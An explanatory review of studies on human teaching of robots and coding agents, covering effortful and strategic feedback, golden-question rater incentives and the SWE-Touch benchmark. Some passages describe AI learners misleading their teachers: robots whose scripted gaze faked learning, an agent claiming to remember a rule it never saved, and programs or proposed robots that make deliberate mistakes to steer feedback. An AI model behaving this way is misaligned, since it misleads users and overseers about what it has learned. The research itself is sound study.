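COIL treats every question as equally demanding for the teacher, but some are harder to answer than others. A learner that chooses its own questions usually picks the one whose answer it is least sure of. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that this can slow the teacher down or lead her to make more mistakes, leaving the robot with fewer or less accurate answers. They designed a strategy that keeps the teacher's workload low by considering how each question follows the one before, and another that combines the two approaches. In a study where 26 people taught a small humanoid robot, the combined strategy was judged a good compromise between how much the robot learned and how hard the teacher worked.

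A robot can learn less from a hard question than from an easy one. A yes-or-no question whose answers seem equally likely to the robot provides one bit if the person always answers correctly, but only 0.19 bits if it is so hard that she gets it wrong a quarter of the time. An easier question, whose answer the robot could already guess with 80% confidence, provides 0.72 bits if she always gets it right. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes a robot that weighs its own uncertainty about the answer against the person's, and stops when further questions aren't worth asking.

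The robot can also make a question easier to answer by saying what the question is about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. She keeps the mug well away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. Their robot keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards what it inferred about people, because her demonstrations were a poor guide to how close to people she wants the mug to come. It then tells her that it is unsure about distance from people, shows her pairs of movements that differ mainly in that distance, and asks which she prefers.

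In a study with 12 participants, discarding the unreliable inferences and naming the uncertain feature each significantly improved what the robot learned from ten questions per task. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. The researchers told the robot what it had failed to learn, so a robot that has to work this out for itself may do worse. Focusing on one feature also left one participant unsure how much to prioritize it over the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, this focus eventually made learning worse because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest.

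### Proposals a person can judge

A coding agent often asks by proposing a change, which the user accepts or rejects. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study what an assistant should propose when the user has limited attention. She may reject a sweeping reorganisation of her code even if it would be an improvement, because checking it would take too long. Their model gives the chance that she accepts as

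P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here ΔV is how much the user would gain from the change, and d is how far the change departs from what she has now. The function g(d) describes how the burden of judging a change grows with d, ρ is how heavily that burden weighs on this user, and κ is how consistently she responds. If the gain equals the burden, she accepts half the time.

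The assistant doesn't know what the user wants or how much she can inspect, and it updates its beliefs about both after each response. The table below uses example values from the paper, where a change of size d brings a gain of d, the burden grows as d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The last column gives the Fisher information, which measures how much one response would help the assistant estimate ρ.

| Size of change | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain now | Information about ρ |
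|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.07 | 4.5 |

Of these sizes, the user is most likely to accept a change of size 1, but size 2 has the highest expected gain and size 3 reveals the most about her limits. She would respond to a very small change in much the same way whatever her limits were, and she would almost certainly reject a very large one, so neither would reveal much. Zhu, Katt and Kaski prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is always one she is more likely to reject than accept.

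Their planner, PROSE-PLAN, therefore looks two proposals ahead. For each proposal, it computes its beliefs after an acceptance and after a rejection, and what to propose next in each case. In the first test, simulated users each wanted to reach the end of one of four branches, and the assistant had five proposals to get them there. When large changes were hard to judge, PROSE-PLAN succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. A planner that learned about the user but looked only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5%, and one that assumed an average user's limits succeeded in 20.0%. When changes were easier to judge, PROSE-PLAN had no advantage.

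A second test allowed only two proposals. The assistant could propose one of two finished designs immediately, or first propose a small step towards one of them and see how the user responded. PROSE-PLAN always began with the small step, and the user ended up with her preferred design in 81.5% of runs. With a planner that also looked two proposals ahead but did not consider what it would learn from the first response, she got it in 55.5%. Her preferred design was worth 5 points to her and the other was worth 4, so the average value of the outcome was only slightly higher with PROSE-PLAN (4.73) than with the other planner (4.54).

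The simulated users behaved exactly as the planner's model assumed, but real users won't. The model also leaves out the time a user spends inspecting a change that she then rejects. A proposal she will probably reject is therefore worth making only if what the assistant learns from it can improve enough later proposals. Small proposals are a safer way to learn. If an agent isn't sure where a programmer wants her API handlers, it could offer to move one, which she could judge in seconds, before offering to reorganise the whole project.

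### Edits without an explanation

Sometimes the user changes a file while the agent is working. The agent then has to decide whether the edit is an instruction to follow elsewhere, an accident or a mistake. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users had made changes in 59.0% of the recorded coding sessions they studied. They built SWE-Touch to test how agents respond when such a change is wrong.

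The main test used 200 real software bugs, each with automatic tests to check the repair. For nearly every bug, a separate AI agent wrote a small, plausible edit based on a mistaken belief about the code. The researchers checked that the edit did not fix the bug and that it stopped the known repair from working. When the agent under test reached the relevant code, the test software inserted the edit, up to three times per task. Each time, a simulated user sent a message defending the edit, and the messages became more insistent.

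Across nine models, the average share of bugs fixed fell from 74.2% to 66.5%. GPT 5.5's share fell by 1.3 percentage points and Qwen3-Coder-480B's by 16.5. Tan and colleagues then examined 526 runs in which a model failed to fix a bug that it had fixed without the edits. The user's conflicting code was still active at the end of 63.3% of these runs, and in another 13.9% the model had replaced it with other incorrect code. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replaced it incorrectly.

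The agents in those runs had a user telling them that the edit was right. In a smaller experiment with four models, Tan and colleagues also inserted the edits silently:

| Model | No edit | Silent edit | Edit with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 81.5% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 70.5% | 66.5% | 69.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 67.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.0% | 71.5% | 71.0% |

Every model did worse after a silent edit, and the messages did not reliably help. Each percentage comes from a single run of the 200 tasks, so a difference of one or two points may be chance. The models did worse because the edits were wrong, not because they were interrupted. Seven models lost an average of 7.2 points when the researchers inserted wrong edits, but only 0.1 points when the edits were a correct step towards the repair.

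An agent could do well on this test by distrusting every edit, but that would be a bad habit in ordinary work, where users often have good reasons for their changes. It is better for the agent to check whether the edit conflicts with the task or the tests.

The messages in SWE-Touch defended wrong edits, so explaining a correct edit may still help even though those messages didn't. Suppose the programmer moves a handler into the handlers folder and says nothing. The agent might think there is a 50% chance that she was following a rule for all handlers, a 40% chance that she had a reason specific to this file, and a 10% chance that she moved it by accident. If she adds "the router only loads handlers from this folder", she rules out the last two and tells the agent which other files the rule covers. The agent can also check her reason against the router's code, and may notice if she is mistaken.

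If writing the reason takes ten seconds, it doubles the time the repair takes her. Suppose it raises the chance that the agent places each later handler correctly from 50% to 90%. She then saves an average of four seconds per handler and makes up the ten seconds by the third handler, as long as the agent keeps the reason somewhere it will read again.

### Telling learning from a lucky retry

An agent that succeeds after a correction may have learned from it, or may only have needed another try. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated these explanations by having language models teach other language models. The student had up to ten attempts at a problem. After each wrong answer, the teacher commented on the mistake, with instructions not to reveal the solution. Thirteen models each served as both teacher and student.

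There were two controls. In self-refinement, the student received only a request to revise its answer. In self-feedback, the same model wrote the comments and attempted the problem. The table shows the average share of problems that students solved within ten attempts.

| Problems | Self-refinement | Self-feedback | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
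| Programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Cupiał and colleagues report that the best available teacher added 9.2 to 16.6 percentage points over self-refinement, although their averages for language puzzles imply that the low end is 9.6. They picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results, which makes teaching look somewhat better than it would if they had chosen the teacher in advance.

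Students also improved by simply retrying. On the mathematics problems, they gained 36.9 points between their first and tenth attempts with the best teacher, and 20.7 points with no feedback. Across the four kinds of problem, retrying without feedback produced between 43% and 56% of the improvement that students made with the best teacher. Someone who attributes all the improvement after her explanation to the explanation itself may therefore be overestimating its effect by about a factor of two.

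Most of the improvement came early, with 30.5–58.1% of the total gain on the second attempt and 70.8–86.8% within the first five. The choice of student explained far more of the variation in improvement than the choice of teacher. For a given student, the gap between the best and worst teachers was still 9 to 16 points on average. But if several clear corrections have failed, switching to another model may help more than rewording them.

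People may teach differently from these models, and the students were retrying the same problem in the same conversation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they could use the feedback on another problem or remember it later. A person can check both by testing the lesson on new requests. Our programmer could test her rule about API handlers like this:

| Test | What she asks for | What a failure suggests |
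|---|---|---|
| A new case | Another handler, in the same session, without mentioning the folder | The agent did not understand the rule or does not apply it |
| A case outside the rule | A helper function that belongs elsewhere | The agent has learned too broad a rule |
| A later session | Another handler on another day, again without a reminder | The agent did not store the rule or does not read it |

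She also needs to know how the agent would do without the lesson. If she wrote the rule in an instruction file, she can remove the line, start a new session and make the same request. If the agent still chooses the right folder every time, she can leave the line out.

One success is weak evidence that the agent learned the lesson. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the lesson worked, and that the agent would choose the right folder 90% of the time if it did and 25% of the time if it didn't. One correct placement raises her confidence to 78%, and three in a row raise it to 98%. A single wrong placement lowers it from 50% to 12%, and two lower it to less than 2%. She will run most of these tests in her ordinary work, since she would be asking for new handlers anyway. She is less likely to notice if the agent applies a rule too broadly, so that is worth testing deliberately.

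### Showing the teacher what has changed

People who can't see what a learner has stored have to judge from its behaviour, which can mislead them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) proposes a scale for how closely a robot's learning follows the teaching. At the bottom, the robot never updates what it knows. Above that, it updates once after the whole session, after each part of it, or continuously. Some robots combine several of these. The paper applies the scale to 20 studies and compares when each robot actually learned with when it would have seemed to the teacher to be learning.

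Scripted responses or gaze movements made some robots look convincingly as if they were learning when they weren't. Teachers wasted effort exaggerating their movements and changing their timing to help these robots. In one study, people made the opposite mistake and gave redundant demonstrations, because the robot didn't learn until the teaching was over and they couldn't see what it still needed. They taught more efficiently and with less mental effort when the robot learned during the teaching and asked for demonstrations.

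Dallas and colleagues recommend that a robot's signals match what it is learning. Their review covers only a few studies, which differ in many other ways, so it can't show how much this would help. Sena and Howard's experiments provide more direct evidence. People taught more efficiently when they could see which cases their robot would now handle.

A coding agent that replies "Got it, I'll remember that" misleads the user in the same way if it hasn't saved anything. It would do better to show her the exact line it saved, say which file it is in and which sessions will load it, and give an example of what it will now do differently. She can then correct a misunderstanding before it causes mistakes.

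A question can also show what the assistant has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes a robot that chooses questions partly for the information in the answer and partly for what the question reveals to the teacher. For example, a coding agent might ask, "Should helper functions that only handlers use go in the handlers folder too?" The programmer learns that the agent has understood the rule for handlers, and the agent learns whether the rule also covers these helpers. The two aims can conflict, because a question that fully shows what the robot knows may have an answer it doesn't need.

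### When to stop teaching

A lesson has probably failed if the agent follows it only after a reminder, or repeats the rule in its plan and then breaks it. It has also failed if the agent gets new handlers right on the day of the lesson but not in the next session. Before rewriting the rule, the programmer should check that the agent loaded it, because better wording won't help if it didn't.

If the agent did read the rule, rewording it is usually worth one attempt. After that, the decision depends on how many handlers are still to come. Suppose rewording takes 30 seconds and a working rule saves a ten-second repair on every later handler. COIL estimates the chance of success at 1/2 before any failure, 1/3 after one and 1/4 after two, so an attempt breaks even at six, nine and 12 remaining handlers, respectively. The time she has already spent teaching shouldn't affect the decision, because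 she can't get it back. If she expects fewer handlers than the break-even number, she should move the files herself, or install a hook if a misplaced file could do real damage.

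## Feedback that people skimp on when it takes effort

A programmer who gives up on teaching an agent a rule for placing files, and moves them herself, has no reason to tell the agent. If the agent treats her silence as approval, it will conclude that its placements have become correct. What a learner can infer from silence depends on how much effort it would have taken to object and whether the person was watching.

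### When an error is too small to correct

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, model a person who works beside a robot arm and can push it when it does something wrong. At each moment, her reward is

θ·φ − λ‖u‖².

Here φ measures features of the robot's movement, such as how close a mug of coffee is to the table, θ is how much each feature matters to her, and u is the force of her push. The last term penalizes effort, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

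A simplified version shows when she will push. Suppose the robot carries the mug d centimetres too high, which loses her d² points. She can lower the arm by x centimetres for λx² points of effort. Stepping in also has a fixed cost, c, because she has to look up from what she is doing and reach over. If she pushes, she loses

(d − x)² + λx² + c.

The best push is x = d/(1 + λ). It leaves her better off than doing nothing only if

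d > √(c(1 + λ)).

With λ = 1 and c = 2, she ignores errors of up to 2 centimetres and corrects half of any larger one. If she is busy and c rises to 8, she ignores errors of up to 4 centimetres. Her silence therefore means only that correcting the error seemed worse to her than leaving it. A robot that doesn't know c can't distinguish a path she likes from one she is putting up with.

The fixed cost is an addition to the published formula. Without it, even a tiny error would be worth correcting with a tiny push, because effort grows with the square of the push. Losey and colleagues' simulations include something similar, since the simulated person steps in only when the robot is off course by more than a set margin.

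Pushes can mislead the robot too. If the mug is 6 centimetres too high and she lowers it by 3, a robot that takes the new height as her ideal will learn only half the correction.

Losey and colleagues' robot updates its estimate of θ by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)].

Here ξ_r is the robot's planned path, ξ_h is the path that her push suggests she wants, Φ adds up the features along each path, and α sets how fast the robot learns. If she doesn't push, the two paths are the same and the estimate doesn't change. The robot thus treats silence as no evidence. This is safer than treating it as approval, but it discards any information in an attentive person's silence.

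In the first user study, ten people worked with this learning robot and with one that gave way when pushed but then returned to its original plan. Both robots started each task with a mistaken aim, such as carrying a cup over a laptop. In all three tasks, people spent less effort and time pushing the robot that learned. The researchers had told them to interact as little as possible, so the study shows that learning saves effort, but not how much people limit their corrections when nobody asks them to.

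### Supervising a good robot and a bad one

Methods that learn from corrections usually assume that people step in only when the robot is clearly going wrong, that they can tell when it is, and that they balance the precision of their corrections against the physical effort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions with 60 people at Yale. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour, and could push the arm whenever they chose.

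Half the participants had a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts without help. The others had an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. The robot's movements were either direct, exaggerated to reveal the target early (which roboticists call legible), or misleading at first. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that successful placements would earn them more money. In fact the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full amount.

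| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| People step in only when the robot has gone wrong by a certain amount | The amount depended on how competent the robot was |
| People can tell when a correction is necessary | Usually, but they made mistakes of both kinds |
| People trade precision against effort | More effort went with more precision, but only weakly |

People stepped in earlier with the competent robot. When the robots moved directly, people first pushed the competent one after 13.5 seconds on average, with 14% of the path left, and the incompetent one after 14.3 seconds, with 5% left. The difference was similar when the robots moved legibly.

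Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust a competent robot for longer. They suggest instead that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Effort could also explain the delay, because the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections, compared with 16 for the competent one, and never improved. Its supervisors had reason to be tired and to doubt that an early push would teach it anything.

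Part of the difference may come from which moves people corrected. They pushed the competent robot in 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent one. At those rates, about a quarter of the corrections to the competent robot were unnecessary. A person who pushes before finding out whether the robot is right will push early.

The reported rates of missed errors are less reliable. Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's errors and 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also report 1,411 corrections to the incompetent robot, which was heading for failure in 1,440 attempts, but the reported miss rates would give only about 1,290 corrections. Swapping the two rates gives 1,409 and also brings the competent robot's total closer to the published count. If someone swapped them by mistake, people missed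 a larger share of the competent robot's errors, as the researchers had first predicted.

Silence was a fairly good sign of success in this study. A rough estimate from the paper's figures, using either the published rates or the counts, is that between 4% and 8% of the attempts that people left alone were failures. But few users watch an assistant as closely as these people watched the robot. They were standing next to it with nothing else to do, they expected to earn more if it succeeded, and a shape in the wrong hole is easy to see.

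The correlation between effort and accuracy ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 across the six groups, so effort would account for at most about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Wang and colleagues count this as support for the third assumption, but the correlation would also arise if people who held the arm longer had more time to position it well. It doesn't show that anyone settled for a sloppy correction to save effort.

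### When feedback takes one key press

In *How humans teach agents*, a much older paper, Knox, Glass and colleagues expected people who knew they were teaching to put in less effort once the learner was doing reasonably well. The researchers had students train a program to play Tetris by pressing one key after a good move and another after a bad one. Of the 57 students in the first experiment, 27 knew that the program was learning from them, and the other 30 thought they were critiquing a recording.

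The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their programs ended up playing about equally well. On both measures, the data favoured no difference over a difference by more than four to one. The students gave feedback by pressing a key, so stopping would have saved them little effort, and the result doesn't show what people would do if each lesson took a minute.

In a second experiment with 79 students, some programs were designed to choose worse moves when their trainer's feedback became less frequent. Knox and colleagues thought this would regain the trainer's attention. It did not significantly increase feedback across the whole group, and these programs ended up playing worse than those that always chose the move they rated best. Among students who trained their programs successfully, the worse moves did draw somewhat more feedback, but the difference was marginal and the comparison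 included only 26 people.

Wang and colleagues propose that a good robot might occasionally make harmless mistakes on purpose so that people stop correcting it unnecessarily. This proposal calls for caution because such mistakes may change how often people give feedback without improving what the robot learns from it.

People can put a lot of effort into teaching when the situation encourages it. In the laundry experiment by Barnard and colleagues, some participants stopped the "trainee robot" before it dropped a garment in the wrong basket. Others described the right basket in more detail after a mistake, including which basket they did not mean. Many seemed to blame themselves. Participants said "sorry" 31 times over garments the robot mishandled and 15 times over the rest, and some doubted their own instructions. Someone who thinks she caused the error has a reason to try a better explanation.

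Barnard and colleagues describe teaching as a common response but do not count how many people did it. Repeating an instruction was also sometimes the only way to finish the job, because in one of the two conditions with deliberate errors, the robot waited for the participant to put the garment back and ask again. Explaining what had gone wrong is better evidence of teaching, because a participant could have repeated the request without explaining the error.

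### Objecting to a coding agent

Users often object to what coding agents do. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7%. Pushback includes corrections (missing information or a new direction), rejections ("undo that") and reports that something doesn't work.

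A language model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with human judges about whether a prompt was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases, so the true rate could be well above or below 45.7%. The developers were also early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool maker's own project.

Not all of these objections are lessons in the same sense. The table below sorts the main responses by what they do for the agent's later behaviour:

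| What the user does | Teaching or working around |
|---|---|
| Explains what the agent misunderstood | Teaching, but only for this session unless the explanation is saved |
| Reports that the result is broken | Teaching, though it leaves the agent to find the cause |
| Rejects the result | Teaching what she does not want, with no hint of what she does |
| Interrupts | Mainly damage control, unless she says why |
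| Deletes or rewrites the code herself | Working around |
| Does the next task without the agent | Working around |

One user in the logs asked an agent to update a README file, a project's introductory document. When the agent started running installation commands instead, the user interrupted it and repeated the original request word for word. The agent could infer that the user didn't want the installation, but it learned nothing about why it had misread the request.

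Users often interrupt an agent when it has finished a plan and is about to carry it out. The step that ends the planning stage makes up 0.1% of all the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Objecting at that moment saves the user from reviewing code she doesn't want, as the effort model predicts. But it is also when she first has a complete plan to object to, so the timing doesn't prove that she was trying to save effort.

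The code gives a rough comparison of teaching an agent and working around it. Agents rewrote 8.1% of the code they had produced, typically after users told them to do it differently. Users deleted 29.8% before saving their work to the project and overwrote about 3% themselves, so they removed or replaced about four lines for every line that an agent reworked. Some deleted code may have been a useful experiment, and users can also explain what was wrong with code they delete. Still, an agent that learned only from what users told it would miss many of their judgments.

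The logging tool does not publish a session if the user abandons everything the agent produced, so these records leave out the most complete form of silence. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were missing because users had abandoned them, and each of those deserved a zero.

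### What developers say about the effort

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Many also said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only about a third mentioned risky commands or files that the agent should not touch.

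One respondent complained, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions", and 38% said they work without an agent when further guidance and correction would take more effort than doing the task themselves. This 38% are applying a version of the break-even rule, probably without counting what the agent might learn for next time. More respondents, 51%, said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. For them, doing the work by hand has a benefit that the rule leaves out.

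Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Acceptance therefore does not always mean that a developer thinks the code is good, but a company that trains its model on accepted code will count these approvals as successes.

These are people's own explanations of their behaviour, so they are better evidence about effort than the session logs, though people often don't know why they acted as they did.

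### Suggestions that get no reply

At Google, an agent called FlowAgent suggests repairs when a developer's code change fails its tests. Developers don't ask for these suggestions, so ignoring them takes no effort. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent posted repairs on 295,508 changes. Developers opened the suggestion for 65,069 of these (22%) and applied it for 28,554 (under 10%).

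Many of the other 90% of suggestions may have been good. Before the launch, three experienced developers judged the agent's repairs on 195 test failures and found 67% of them correct. If the same share of the posted repairs was correct, developers left at least 85% of the correct ones unused. Most developers never opened the suggestion, so they can't have rejected it for its contents.

FlowAgent found repairs for a further 126,310 changes but withheld them because the developer had edited or submitted the code in the meantime. These were 30% of all the changes for which it found a repair. A quarter of developers edit their code within about seven minutes of learning that a test has failed, while the agent's successful repairs took a median of almost ten minutes. Many of the developers who were not shown a repair had presumably typed one themselves. Their edits were not a response to the agent's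 suggestion, because they never saw it.

A developer who sees the agent's suggestion but types her own repair is working around the agent. Google could still learn from her repair by comparing it with the suggestion. But a difference between the two wouldn't necessarily mean the suggestion was wrong, because she may already have had her own solution in mind.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

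Companies also pay people to rate model outputs, which gives raters a reason to provide feedback even if they don't benefit from what the model learns. But payment creates a problem economists call moral hazard. The company sees the ratings but not the effort behind them, so under a flat fee, someone who clicks at random earns as much as someone who reads every answer.

A common remedy is to hide golden questions, whose answers the company already knows, among the ordinary ones. The company pays a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. Suppose there are ten golden questions with two possible answers each. A guesser gets each one right half the time, and a careful rater gets it right 90% of the time. If the pass mark is eight, the guesser passes with probability

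(45 + 10 + 1)/2¹⁰ = 5.5%,

where 45, 10 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly eight, nine and ten right. The careful rater passes 93.0% of the time. If careful work on the whole batch takes effort worth c, a bonus of B makes it worthwhile when

B(0.930 − 0.055) > c,

so B has to be more than about 1.14 times c. Other pass marks need different bonuses:

| Pass mark | Guesser passes | Careful rater passes | Smallest bonus | Average paid per careful rater |
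|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17.2% | 98.7% | 1.23c | 1.21c |
| 8 | 5.5% | 93.0% | 1.14c | 1.06c |
| 9 | 1.1% | 73.6% | 1.38c | 1.01c |
| 10 | 0.1% | 34.9% | 2.88c | 1.00c |

A pass mark of eight requires the smallest bonus. A stricter mark would slightly lower the company's average payout because fewer people would pass, but careful raters would often miss the bonus through bad luck. At a pass mark of ten, about two in three careful raters would miss it, and many of them would look for other work. Asking more golden questions helps both the company and the raters. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, the required bonus falls to about 1.05c.

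The scheme works only if raters can't recognise the golden questions. If ten of the 100 questions in a batch are golden and a rater can spot them, she can answer those ten carefully and guess the rest. She then earns the bonus just as often for a tenth of the effort.

A rater can also skim. Suppose skimming takes half the effort of careful work and gives her 75% accuracy, so she passes the eight-out-of-ten test 52.6% of the time. With a bonus of 1.2c, her net gain is 0.12c from careful work, 0.07c from guessing, and 0.13c from skimming. A bonus large enough to make careful work better than guessing can therefore still leave skimming as the best choice. The bonus has to exceed about 1.24c to make careful work the best choice.

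A rater who asks a chatbot is harder to deter, because she gets good accuracy for almost no effort. In Baumann and colleagues' tests of automatic labelling, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the human verdict on whether a prompt was pushback in 83 of 100 cases. A rater who copied answers from a model that accurate would pass the test 77% of the time. If copying takes no effort, the bonus for honest work would have to exceed six times c. If the model is as accurate as the careful rater, a rater who copies from it passes just as often as the careful one, so no bonus of this kind is large enough.

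Golden questions also need answers that careful people agree on. Two of the SWE-chat researchers, who had refined the labelling instructions together, agreed on 85 of 90 prompts when deciding whether each was pushback, and on 80 when sorting them into four categories. A question about which of two poems is better may have no answer that is fair to test people on.

### Haste and AI use among paid respondents

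The developer survey by Wu and colleagues shows how common careless or automated answers can be when respondents are paid. The researchers offered US$6 for each valid response to a survey meant to take 20–30 minutes, and received 583 submissions. They first removed 122, including 27 that failed attention checks, 43 duplicates and five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models.

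The researchers discarded far more submissions for being too fast. Of the 379 remaining submissions from social media and referrals, 251 had taken less than 13 minutes. None of the 82 from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, was that fast. The researchers later excluded some slower responses too, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which looks like text pasted from a chatbot.

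Survey respondents and people who rate model outputs do different tasks but have a similar incentive, because they are paid for answers and the researcher can't see how much effort went into them. Respondents from both sources could earn $6 for the same survey, so the contrast between the two groups suggests that effort and pay are not the whole explanation. Social media may have attracted more people who only wanted the money, or more bots run to collect it. The speed limit may also have removed some honest respondents who read quickly.

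### Whether effort is really the cause

To show that effort causes poor feedback, an experiment must change only the effort. Shahriari and colleagues' comparison of text-based feedback comes closest. In it, the quality of free writing dropped sharply late in the session. Repetition alone can't explain that drop, because the other groups also reviewed clip after clip. But besides taking more effort than marking words, free writing gives people no reminder of which details to check.

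In the developer survey, people who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to approve code they did not fully understand, with a correlation of 0.24. This is consistent with the demands of monitoring leading people to approve such code, but people who don't understand the code may instead find monitoring harder.

People can also give feedback less often when it takes no more effort. In their first experiment, Knox and colleagues told the students training a program to press a key whenever it made a good or bad move. In the second, they told them to press one if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the program. Feedback became less frequent, though pressing a key was just as easy. The students may have thought the researchers wanted less of it. If a company's users rarely click the thumbs-down button, the cause could therefore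 be the company's wording as well as the effort of clicking.

Researchers could run a cleaner test with a robot arm that makes the same errors for everyone but is stiff for half the participants and light for the rest. In the simplified model above, with c = 2, raising λ from 1 to 3 raises the smallest error worth correcting from 2 centimetres to about 2.8, and people should then correct a quarter of each larger error instead of half. If people with the stiff arm left larger errors uncorrected and gave smaller corrections, effort would be the likely reason, since the robot's competence and the instructions would be the same for both groups.

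## Feedback that people distort to steer the AI

People sometimes give up time or money to change what an AI learns from them. A listener might skip a song she enjoys so that her music app won't play ten more like it. Feedback like this, which departs from a person's real choice in order to steer the system, is called strategic. It can do more damage than careless feedback, because careless mistakes partly cancel out when a system combines many people's answers, while a person who is steering the system pushes it the same way every time.

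### Paying to make an AI fair

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1, but people often turn down offers of less than about $3.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. They told some responders that their choices would train an AI to make offers, and these responders changed their behaviour to teach the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. An earlier paper by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, describes two experiments of this kind. Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half supposedly from other people. Those training an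 AI saw a webcam icon and a reminder with every offer.

The 2023 paper shows acceptance rates only in graphs, but its test statistics allow a rough estimate of how much less often the trainers accepted unfair offers, meaning those of $1 to $3:

| What the researchers told the trainers | Trainers / control group | Drop in acceptance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| You will meet this AI later (first experiment) | 110 / 103 | 0.36 |
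| You will meet this AI later (second experiment) | 127 / 101 | 0.62 |
| Only other people will meet this AI (second experiment) | 107 / 101 | 0.69 |

By the usual conventions, these effects are small to medium in the first experiment and medium to large in the second. The two groups of trainers in the second experiment did not differ significantly. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports similar results from another version in which nobody would ever meet the AI.

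Teaching the AI to be fair cost participants little. They received 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round. If each amount came up equally often, someone who accepted every offer could expect a bonus of 17.5 cents, and someone who rejected every unfair offer could expect 12.5 cents. The follow-up session paid 15%, so the AI would have had to offer only about 33 cents more per round to make up the 5-cent loss. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* mentions a cost of "a few bucks". At the 2023 rates, that describes the sums in the game, not the money people took home. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to teach fairness if more money were at stake.

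Participants also kept giving up money after the training had ended. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, they returned two or three days later and played as they had before, even though the researchers had told them they were no longer training an AI. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit, but people may also have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent.

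### Why they did it

People paid to train an AI they would never meet, which self-interest can't explain. They may have been concerned about fairness, but Kool, one of the researchers, is not sure that they were thinking about the AI's future behaviour. Participants did not have to explain their choices, and he told WashU that they "could just be taking the easy way out" by following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Being watched might have strengthened that tendency, but people who were training the AI still rejected more unfair offers after the researchers removed the webcam icon.

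Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested the motive by reversing the AI's role, so that it would learn to respond to offers participants would make in a later session. Someone who planned to make money should have accepted unfair offers, both to earn more immediately and to teach the AI to accept her own unfair offers later. Participants rejected them anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. Designers therefore can't assume that people will distort their feedback only when they profit from it.

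### Who reads the notice

Companies increasingly have to tell people that their data will train AI and ask for their consent. That could change the data, because people who consent may differ from those who refuse, and people may behave differently once they know about the training or have read what it is for.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, separated these possibilities with two more ultimatum game experiments. In the first, some participants could choose whether to let their data train an AI for future participants and whether to read how this would work. Most allowed the training, and most did not read the details. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. In the second, participants spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and the two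 notices had about the same effect on their behaviour.

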